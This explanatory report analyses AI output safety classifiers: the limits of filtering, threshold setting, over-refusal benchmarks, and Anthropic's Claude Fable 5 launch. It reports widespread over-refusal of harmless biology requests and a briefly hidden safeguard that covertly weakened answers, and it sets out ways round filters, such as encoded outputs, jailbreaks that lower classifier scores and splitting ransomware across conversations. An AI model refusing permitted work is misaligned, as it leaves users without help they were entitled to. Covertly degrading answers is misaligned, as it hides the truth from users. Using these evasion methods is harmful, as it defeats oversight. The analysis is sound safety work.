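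Anthropic's classifier and the monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) both forecast whether an unfinished answer will become harmful. In most of the monitor's tests, an answer counts as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row, so the model can write another token after the first. Forecasting can stop an answer before the harmful part appears, but it can also stop an answer that would have been harmless. In Schneider's terms, a gate that does this enforces a stricter rule than the written policy.

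### Limits on what any filter can decide

A gate that buffers the whole answer still has to judge it. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model could produce any finite text, a perfect gate would exist only for policies where an algorithm can decide whether any given text complies. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action does not, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would. For an agent, it may be easier to control the action itself. A monitor that can inspect and stop every command can block exactly the "delete" commands, even though no gate could always predict from a program's text whether it would delete anything.

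No algorithm can sort all statements of arithmetic into true and false, but this result doesn't cover claims about people, such as mayors. A gate that judges defamation often lacks the facts it needs, which is a more ordinary problem.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model can follow any instructions for encoding its answer reversibly, and that the gate doesn't know which codes the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking text might then encode a forbidden one, so a gate that judges outputs by their meaning must permit everything or nothing. This holds even when answers are limited in length. The paper doesn't show that ordinary users ask for encoded answers or that current models could follow every such instruction, and it acknowledges that models often make mistakes in this kind of task.

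Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, assume that some cryptographic puzzles can't be solved faster than a set time. Under that assumption, they prove that a model can exist whose dangerous prompts can't be told from innocent ones by any filter much faster than the model. They prove a similar result for outputs, which applies even to some filters that run for longer than the model. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. The theorems don't show that today's chatbots are such models, and the researchers concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. But they note that contrived flaws have caused real damage before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a weakness that had seemed only theoretical.

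None of these theorems gives an error rate for everyday use. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some gate blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. Undecidability alone therefore doesn't force a high average error, although they don't offer a general way to build such a gate.

### Whether an incomplete gate is pointless

People sometimes argue from these limits, or from the latest jailbreak, that gates are pointless. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

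1. Under any broad policy, some forbidden outputs will get past the gate.
2. A determined user will find a way to obtain one.
3. Once that happens, the harm is as great as it would have been without the gate.
4. The gate also has costs, since it blocks harmless answers, delays others and uses computation.
5. A gate therefore adds costs and prevents no harm.

The first premise is reasonable for broad policies, though a gate can perfectly enforce a narrow one, such as a list of banned phrases. The second is often true, but it applies only to determined users. Somebody who tries on a whim to make a fake nude of a colleague may give up after two refusals. Some violations involve no attacker, as when a shop's chatbot prints a customer's card number by mistake. Determined users also have to spend time, and the paid attackers who tested Anthropic's classifiers sometimes needed days.

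The argument fails at the third premise for most policies. That premise is most plausible for information that can spread from a single leak, such as working instructions for a weapon. A fake intimate image harms the person it shows, so stopping nine out of ten spares most of the victims, unless the blocked users switch to a model without a gate. The fourth premise is true, but it is a reason to compare a gate's drawbacks with its benefits.

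Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss from one use of the model is at least `α × σ × λ`, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that an attack succeeds, and λ is the smallest loss that a success would cause. Suppose one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least £2,000. The expected loss is then at least £1 per use. If a gate cuts the success rate to 5%, this minimum falls to 10p, and if the extra effort deters some attackers, α falls as well.

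The same formula shows when a gate is not enough. If a successful attack could kill thousands of people, even a tiny σ leaves a large expected loss, and a low error rate on ordinary traffic doesn't change that. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, where engineers expect some attacks to succeed and add other protections, such as restricting access and monitoring users. They also point out that a user can ask for the harmless parts of a piece of ransomware in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Each output complies with the policy, so a gate that checks single answers has nothing to block.

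Blocking more can also be unsafe. Amer and colleagues argue that a gate may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs, for example when a security tool refuses to describe an unfamiliar attack to the person defending against it. They recommend replacing requirements of the form "never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker. For example, a company might accept one missed violation in 10,000 ordinary requests, and one success in 20 attempts by a skilled attacker with a day to work.

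## Where to set the threshold

A gate's threshold trades false positives against false negatives, so the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common violations are in the content the gate checks.

### The cost rule

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that an output breaks the policy. Let C_fp be the loss from a false positive and C_fn the loss from a false negative, and assume correct decisions cause no loss.

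1. If the gate blocks the output, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp.
2. If the gate releases the output, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_fn.
3. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp.

Rearranging the third line gives the threshold:

`block if p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)`

If missing a violation is as bad as wrongly blocking an output, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001. The gate should then block an output that has a 0.2% chance of breaking the policy, even though the output is almost certainly harmless.

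The rule works only if p is a realistic probability, and a classifier's raw score often isn't. Suppose half of the training examples were violations, but only one in 10,000 real exchanges is. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training set. In real traffic, harmless exchanges outnumber violations by 9,999 to 1, so the odds fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.0009. That is just under the threshold of 0.001, so the gate should release the output despite its high score. This correction assumes that real traffic otherwise resembles the training examples.

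Operators usually have to guess how much harm a miss or a wrong block does, and this varies by subject. A bank might accept a few share tips but no leaked account numbers, and set a different threshold for each. The harm of a wrong block also depends on how the gate enforces it. If a less capable model answers the blocked request, the user loses less than if the request were refused, which justifies a lower threshold. When misses do far more harm than wrong blocks, halving the harm of a wrong block roughly halves the threshold.

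### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a gate checks one million exchanges, of which 100 violate the policy. If it catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, it blocks 95 violations and about 500 harmless exchanges, so only about 16% of its blocks are correct. Even with a tiny false positive rate, most of a classifier's blocks can be wrong when harmless exchanges far outnumber violations.

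This doesn't mean that the threshold is too low. Suppose the operator lowers it further, so that the gate catches 98 violations but wrongly blocks 0.3% of harmless exchanges. If a wrong block costs 1 unit, the totals are:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 500 | 3,000 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 16% | 3% |
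| Total cost if a miss costs 999 | 5,495 | 4,998 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 1,000 | 3,200 |

The lower threshold is better at 999 to 1, even though 97% of its blocks are wrong, but it is much worse at 100 to 1.

The totals also don't show which users are wrongly blocked. Wrong blocks cluster around the subjects the policy covers, because harmless text about a virus resembles harmful text about a virus far more than a recipe does. If biologists account for 1,000 of the million exchanges and receive 400 of the original 500 wrong blocks, the gate wrongly blocks 40% of their exchanges and about one in 10,000 of everyone else's, while the overall rate is still 0.05%.

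Wrong refusals are a heavier burden in automated research. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that when a model runs a chain of protein-design tools, a refusal at any step ends the whole job. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of a wrong refusal, about 64% of jobs will fail.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic knowingly imposed such a burden on biologists when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its earlier gates had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5's gates sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

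Anthropic said it was worried about well-resourced attackers and about how much practical science the model could now do. In one test, models of Fable's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models without specific training for the task. The virus is useful for delivering gene therapies, but the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

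Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, describes the safeguards as tuned first for robustness, even though this interferes with some harmless technical work.

Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) as it restored the model after a US government order had taken it offline. The document explains the safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that the gate blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

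Under the cost rule, a safety margin is the range between the threshold and 0.5, and any operator who considers a miss worse than a wrong block will have one. The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which the cost rule ignores. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.7 to 0.3, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 releases it, but one with a threshold of 0.1 still blocks it. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks get only as far as the margin and so unlock nothing dangerous.

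A new classifier that blocked a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### What users and testers found

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This figure is a poor measure of errors because it doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, and it averages biologists with millions of people who never mention biology.

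Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected complaints from the first two days. Mike Famulare, a disease modelling scientist, reported that Fable switched models on the first turn of nearly every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, said that the word "cancer" set off the gate. Other users reported blocks while editing a security architect's CV. Anthropic didn't give Claburn a false positive rate, but a spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict.

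Journalists and early testers had similar experiences. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the weaker model answered the question "What is protein?", though the same question worked soon afterwards. Tech Brew reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was impressed by the model but found the guardrails tripped "way too often".

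Complaints can't establish a false-positive rate, because people rarely post about questions that worked. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a pseudonymous tester, offers a small systematic check. The tester used the same software to send Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5's gate blocked |
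|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus answered all 120 questions, including one about natural selection among giraffes that Fable's gate blocked. The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects. With 15 questions in each subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the gap between biology and mathematics would be very hard to explain by chance.

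Professional evaluators had the same trouble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The cybersecurity result differs sharply from the one in the small MMLU test, possibly because the gate allows exam questions about security concepts but not requests to do security work.

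Vals AI also scored the model twice, once with Opus answering the blocked questions and once counting each refusal as a failure. The firm's overall index barely changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the gate must have refused more than a third of those questions.

### The August change

In early August 2026, Anthropic switched to the retrained biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke by then, and some users had reported sessions that stopped mid-task.

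The change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back, by then to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. If the new classifier removed 850 of every 1,000 fallbacks, and most of the other 150 were in virology labs, a virologist might not have noticed any improvement.

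This was still the case in late 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, says that a large fraction of requests in these fields may fall back, and it adds drug design to the list. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5.5, which belongs to a second line of models, has similar biology classifiers.

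An operator can reduce wrong blocks by raising the threshold, which lets more violations through, or by improving the classifier, which can avoid that tradeoff. Anthropic attributes the August gain to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. But it published no miss rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether some of the 85% came from letting more violations through.

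The meaning of "false positive" also varies. Anthropic's August announcement counts harmless requests in the safety margin as false positives. Its system card for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses that the company didn't intend the classifier to block, which appears to leave the margin out. Under the second definition, a company can widen its margin and still report fewer false positives. Anthropic reports both a wider margin and fewer false positives for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity gate than for Fable 5's at launch. The company's help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no figures.

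### Measuring unnecessary refusals

Researchers call an unnecessary refusal an over-refusal. They usually measure over-refusal by sending a system harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting how many it refuses. Most tests can't distinguish a gate's block from a refusal that developers trained into the model, so they measure the whole system.

Two older benchmarks set the pattern. XSTest contains 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, along with matching unsafe ones. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran these and two other benchmarks on 21 open-weight models, and had language models judge the answers. Results on OR-Bench varied enormously:

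| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). A model can have low or high rates of both errors, so a high refusal rate is not proof of safety. These are mostly small, older models, and the two judges agreed much less about which answers were harmful than about which were refusals.

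The errors also fell unevenly across groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Another Llama model refused to answer a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 open models with prompts that gave the user a social identity. Newer Llama and Qwen models needlessly refused fewer of these prompts than older ones did, but Gemma 2 needlessly refused many more than the first Gemma.

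Weidener and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate the danger of a request from its wording. It has 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in each set involve the same kind of work on different proteins, such as a human protein, one from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. The team sent each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

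Each model's score is its refusal rate on the most sensitive tasks minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of the tasks in both groups scores zero, the same as a model that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the sensitive tasks, which suggests that it was refusing more ordinary work for no gain in safety.

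The score counts every refusal of a sensitive task as correct, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. The team therefore wrote 15 separate prompts that ask for help causing harm and have no protective purpose. Seven models refused these every time, while three refused only one attempt in 75.

Nearly all of the refusals by Anthropic's models in the study carried the same safety-policy label. When the researchers changed the system prompt in a smaller test, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. This is what one would expect if a gate outside the model were making most of the decisions, since such a gate doesn't follow the system prompt.

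Extra context can make models refuse less or more. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that listen to audio. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%, but every model's average refusal rate fell when a written description of the background accompanied the sound. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of small models in criminal-law work, found that stating legal authority for a request could increase refusals. It cites a similar result in cybersecurity. A professional who explains why a request is legitimate may therefore make a refusal more likely.

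### How much each mistake really costs

The case for accepting many false positives depends on C_fn being large. Suppose a wrong block wastes £1 of someone's time and a missed request about weapons causes an average of £1 million in harm. The threshold is then about one in a million, and few biology questions would seem safe enough to pass. Anthropic could add that users blocked in June still got an answer from Opus, and that a narrower gate would have delayed the launch for everyone.

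Nobody knows the average harm to within a factor of a thousand. If it is £1,000, the threshold would be about one in a thousand, and if it is £1 billion, the threshold would be one in a billion. An operator can use the rule to justify blocking almost anything by estimating the harm high enough, so any operator who relies on it should publish the estimate.

A wrong block can also cost far more than £1. Fallback reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those where the gate brought in Opus, though the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Harmless medical work often depends on dangerous material. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on snake venom. If a gate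 delays a treatment, the refusal rate doesn't measure the harm to patients.

C_fn should also count only the harm that the gate could have prevented. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, a miss adds little harm. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon technique, every other model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit that Fable had produced. For biology, the company says its tests found that Fable could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, which would justify a much lower threshold. That justification weakens as other models gain the same capabilities. Weidener and colleagues consider it an open question whether cautious filters mainly prevent serious harm or mainly obstruct research.

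Some of the conflict disappears if the operator knows who is asking. Suppose a request about a toxin has a one in 500 chance of being malicious if it comes from the general public, and one in 50,000 if it comes from a laboratory whose identity the operator has checked. With a threshold of 0.001, the gate should block the public request and release the laboratory's, although the text is identical. Anthropic now runs a verification programme for life-science organisations on this principle. A student or independent researcher outside such an organisation is still treated as a member of the public.

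## What happens to a blocked output and what the user is told

When a gate finds a violation, its operator has to choose what the user gets instead. A wrong block might cost the user a minute if another model answers, or a week if the user never learns that anything happened. The main options are:

| Response | What the user gets | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A message and no answer | No version of the output would be acceptable, as with a sexual image of a child |
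| Cut off | The answer up to the point where the gate stopped it | The user is already reading when the violation appears |
| Redact | The answer with part of it masked | The violation is a separate item, such as a card number |
| Rewrite | A changed answer | One claim is wrong and the rest is fine |
| Answer in general terms | A new answer with less detail | The subject is acceptable but the detail is dangerous |
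| Fall back | An answer from a weaker model | The danger comes from the stronger model's skill |
| Hold for human review | Nothing until a person decides | Mistakes are costly and the user can wait |
| Release and log | The original answer | The evidence is weak, or the operator is testing a new rule |

An answer that stops halfway can mislead the user, for example by stating what a drug treats but not the maximum dose. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells programmers to discard such partial answers. A rewritten answer is a new output, so the gate has to check it again.

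Human review is most practical for agents, whose actions can often wait. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions until a person approves them, and to refuse them if the review system is down. OpenAI also monitors its Astra models for unauthorised actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action, but a task running through the API stops. User review can help when the model may have overstepped, but it wouldn't stop a malicious user, who would approve the action.

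### Fallback on the Claude Fable models

In late 2026, Anthropic handles flagged requests to its Fable models differently by subject:

| What the gate detects | Who answers | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Nobody | Yes |

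The second category is narrow and includes large-scale training systems and the design of AI chips. The last category is meant to hinder distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output.

In Claude's apps, the switch happens automatically. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the gate again because the flagged message is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Opus has its own gate, which may block the request too.

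The gate checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results, connected services and Claude's memory of the user. Someone who asks for a summary of a folder can therefore trigger a block because one of the files is a virology paper. Mike Famulare, the disease modelling scientist, got a block after typing only "hello!", possibly because Claude's memory mentioned his work.

A developer's instructions can have the same effect. Many developers ask a model to fill in a "scratchpad" before it answers, and Anthropic warns that this can look like an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. The wording may be in a system prompt or tool description, where the user never sees it. Since this category has no fallback, the user gets no answer to an innocent question until the developer changes the instructions.

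Fallback preserves much, but not all, of the model's usefulness. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks, and 20.9% of the attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 (the same model without those safeguards) and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts that fell back account for the whole 3.7-point gap between Fable and Mythos, the success rate on those attempts dropped by about 18 percentage points (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

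### What programmers see and pay

The API does not switch models unless the programmer asks it to. A blocked request returns the "refusal" stop marker, a category and a short explanation, for example that the request could enable cyber harm. Both the category and the explanation can be empty. The marker alone doesn't prove that the gate acted, because the model's own refusals can carry it too, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. The category identifies the classifier responsible.

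A programmer can turn on Anthropic's recommended fallbacks or name up to three models to try in order after a refusal. The response then identifies the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another. If the user has already seen part of the blocked answer, the next model continues from there; otherwise, it starts again. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands.

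After a fallback, the API stores which model answered for about an hour and sends later messages in that conversation straight to that model. This avoids paying for repeated blocks. The later answers still include the model's name, but they have no marker for the switch. The programmer decides whether to show any of this information to the product's users.

Suppose a programmer sends Fable a 10,000-token prompt, the gate blocks it before any output, and Opus answers. The programmer pays only for Opus if the subject was cybersecurity, but also pays Fable's rate for the 10,000 tokens if it was biology. When the gate stops an answer midway, the programmer pays for the prompt and the text written so far, whatever the subject. A credit offsets the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model.

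Anthropic charges for early blocks to disrupt attackers who probe the gate at scale, and says it chose the categories with few false positives. But the biology gate has a safety margin, so a virologist with a legitimate question may pay for a refusal and then for a weaker answer.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users could see its fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, but not its safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models. The 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would answer these requests itself, but that Anthropic would make the answers less effective and the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

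According to the card, Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model read it, add numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or apply a small set of retrained parameters. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic later disclosed that early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It worried about speeding up AI development at companies that might not take matching precautions, and its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic defended keeping the restriction secret by arguing that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing. It said a hidden one could target requests more narrowly, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives.

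Hiding blocks from users gives some protection against probing. An attacker who sees a block learns that a phrasing failed and can keep changing it until one works. Operators usually defend against this with a wide safety margin, which can be smaller if attackers can't tell whether an output was blocked.

Secrecy would have offered less protection against a capable rival, though. An AI company could run code from Fable and from another model and compare how well each worked. Anyone could also already read in the system card that the safeguard existed.

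The objection to secrecy is that users can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Suppose a university researcher asks Fable for code to train a small model, and the gate wrongly flags the request. The code runs but trains the model badly. The researcher might spend weeks looking for the fault, or publish a paper concluding that the method doesn't work. If the block had been visible, the researcher would have used another model that afternoon. With secret intervention, other users would have had to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary error or deliberate. Outsiders couldn't have tested Anthropic's claim of very few false positives either, because the people affected wouldn't have known to complain.

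*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions to the covert restriction. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI reported fears that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would prevent academic research.

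Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz considered it legitimate for Anthropic to keep competitors from building frontier models with Fable, but called the original policy a serious mistake.

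Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason given in the API. It revised the system card on 11 June. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The restriction stayed, and Willison wrote that dropping it entirely would have been much better.

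### Notice and reasons

OpenAI's notices are less specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says some requests go through an extra check that can delay the response. In June 2026, users might see an offer to retry with a faster, possibly less capable model, or the message "This content can't be shown", according to OpenAI. The company says a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user broke its rules.

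OpenAI advises people with legitimate requests to narrow them, for instance by asking how to fix a security flaw and leaving out details of how to exploit it. This advice also helps attackers a little. Naming the exact sentence that triggered the gate would help honest users more, but it would give attackers the kind of feedback that worried Anthropic in June, so naming only a broad category is a compromise.

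OpenAI has also rerouted some flagged requests in its coding tool, Codex, to another model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the command-line version shows a notice and the API logs record which model responded.

OpenAI may also temporarily revoke access to the models concerned if the API detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may revoke access only for the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access.

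A business that builds its own product often writes the refusal message its customers see. A user of a shop's chatbot may see only "Sorry, I can't help with that", while the shop's programmers can check their logs for the category that triggered the block. If the chatbot itself explains the refusal, its explanation may be unreliable. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models sometimes give dubious reasons for refusing.

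### Appeals

Formal appeals at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly concern accounts and published material. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* provides an appeal form for banned users, a review button for members of a paused organisation, and an email address for people who dispute a warning. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists enforcement actions such as limiting accounts, stopping people from sharing content, and restricting custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure). OpenAI "may notify" the people affected and give reasons, and they can appeal by email or through support.

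When a single answer is blocked, Anthropic and OpenAI mainly offer the user a way to send feedback. Claude users can report a wrong block, and Anthropic uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-down button where there is one. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request, the user can send support the exact message, the time and a description of the task. These reports may improve the gate, but they are unlikely to get the user an answer in time. Formal reviews can also be slow. In the UK, OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* gives a target of 10 business days for reports, appeals and complaints.

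The available figures on appeals also concern accounts. Anthropic's *Platform Security* reports 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals in the second half of 2024. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but that isn't the error rate for bans, because many wrongly banned people may never have appealed. It is even weaker evidence of how often individual answers are wrongly blocked.

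### Whether the law requires reasons

The most detailed duty to give reasons is in Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains, a hosting service that restricts someone's content or account must state:

- what it restricted and, where relevant, where and for how long
- the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means
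- the law or contract term that the content breaks, and why
- how the person can challenge the decision

This duty fits a removed post much better than a blocked answer. The text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* covers restrictions on "information provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user. In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Bassini and Palumbo point out that a chatbot's user provides only the prompt and the AI generates the output.

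Suppose the satirist from earlier asks a chatbot for the flyer and the gate blocks the finished picture. Article 17 probably doesn't apply, because the satirist didn't provide the picture. The satirist did write the prompt and could argue that the chatbot company restricted it. But Article 17's rule on content concerns restrictions on visibility, such as removal or demotion, and declining to answer a prompt may not hide it from anyone. If the gate instead releases the flyer, the satirist posts it on a social network, and the network removes it, the network must give reasons.

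The case is stronger for material that users create and the company stores. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts and custom GPTs. If so, OpenAI would owe a statement of reasons to anyone whose custom GPT it removed. OpenAI already includes ChatGPT in its DSA reports, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through its complaints system. That wording doesn't make clear whether a blocked answer counts. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The designation doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, because lawyers disagree about whether search engines are hosting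 services.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, but that right would not ordinarily cover a chatbot's refusal to draw a flyer. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act doesn't address content moderation, while the DSA is aimed at content from users.

Extending Article 17 to blocked answers might not tell users much. The law requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that it sets no benchmark for how precise or specific they must be. The paper cites research showing that more than 99.8% of the statements platforms file in the EU's public database rely on the platform's own terms rather than a law. Most of them report only that the content broke those terms.

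## Who sets the policy

Up to five parties can change what a user receives: the state, the developer that trained the model, the host that runs it, the deployer that builds a product on it, and the user. An output normally has to satisfy all of them. As Schneider showed, a second gate can't release an answer that the first one blocked, so each party can add restrictions for those below it. Loosening restrictions is harder because a party can remove only its own rules or those a higher party left adjustable.

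| Party | What it can tighten | What it can loosen | Where the rules are written |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Which outputs are lawful and who may use a model | Its own restrictions, or a supplier's terms if the supplier agrees | Laws, export orders, government contracts |
| Developer | What its models do on any service it controls | Its own rules, for everyone or for chosen users | Usage policy, behaviour specification, classifier constitution |
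| Host | What passes through its cloud service | Its own filter | Terms of service, cloud filter settings |
| Deployer | Subjects, words and users allowed in its product | Settings that the developer and host leave open | System prompt, filter settings, staff permissions |
| User | Their own account, or a child's | Very little, except by proving their age or profession | Account settings, verification forms |

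Suppose the satirist asks for the flyer in a homework app. The law, the developer and the host all allow political satire, but the app's owner has banned politics. The owner, not the satirist, could lift that ban. If the host's violence filter had blocked the flyer instead, the owner might be able to raise the filter's threshold. Microsoft, for example, lets customers adjust the severity levels of its filters but requires approval to turn them off. If the developer's gate had blocked the flyer, the owner and the host could only ask the developer for an exception.

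A usage policy is part of a contract and sets out what customers may do with the model, while a behaviour specification describes how the model should respond. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks OpenAI's own rules above deployers' instructions, and deployers' instructions above users', to guide the model when instructions conflict. It also marks some behaviour as a default that others may change. A gate outside the model doesn't rank instructions, so a deployer who wants a different verdict has to change a setting or obtain a different level of access.

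### Stricter rules for teenagers

ChatGPT applies stricter rules to users OpenAI believes are under 18. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes changes the company announced on 30 October. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons, even when nothing suggests they intend violence. Users of all ages will get less detail about past mass attacks, and ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person.

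OpenAI has to estimate most users' ages. When it began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, it said the system used signals such as the age of the account and when the person was usually active. Adults the system misjudged could confirm their age with a selfie.

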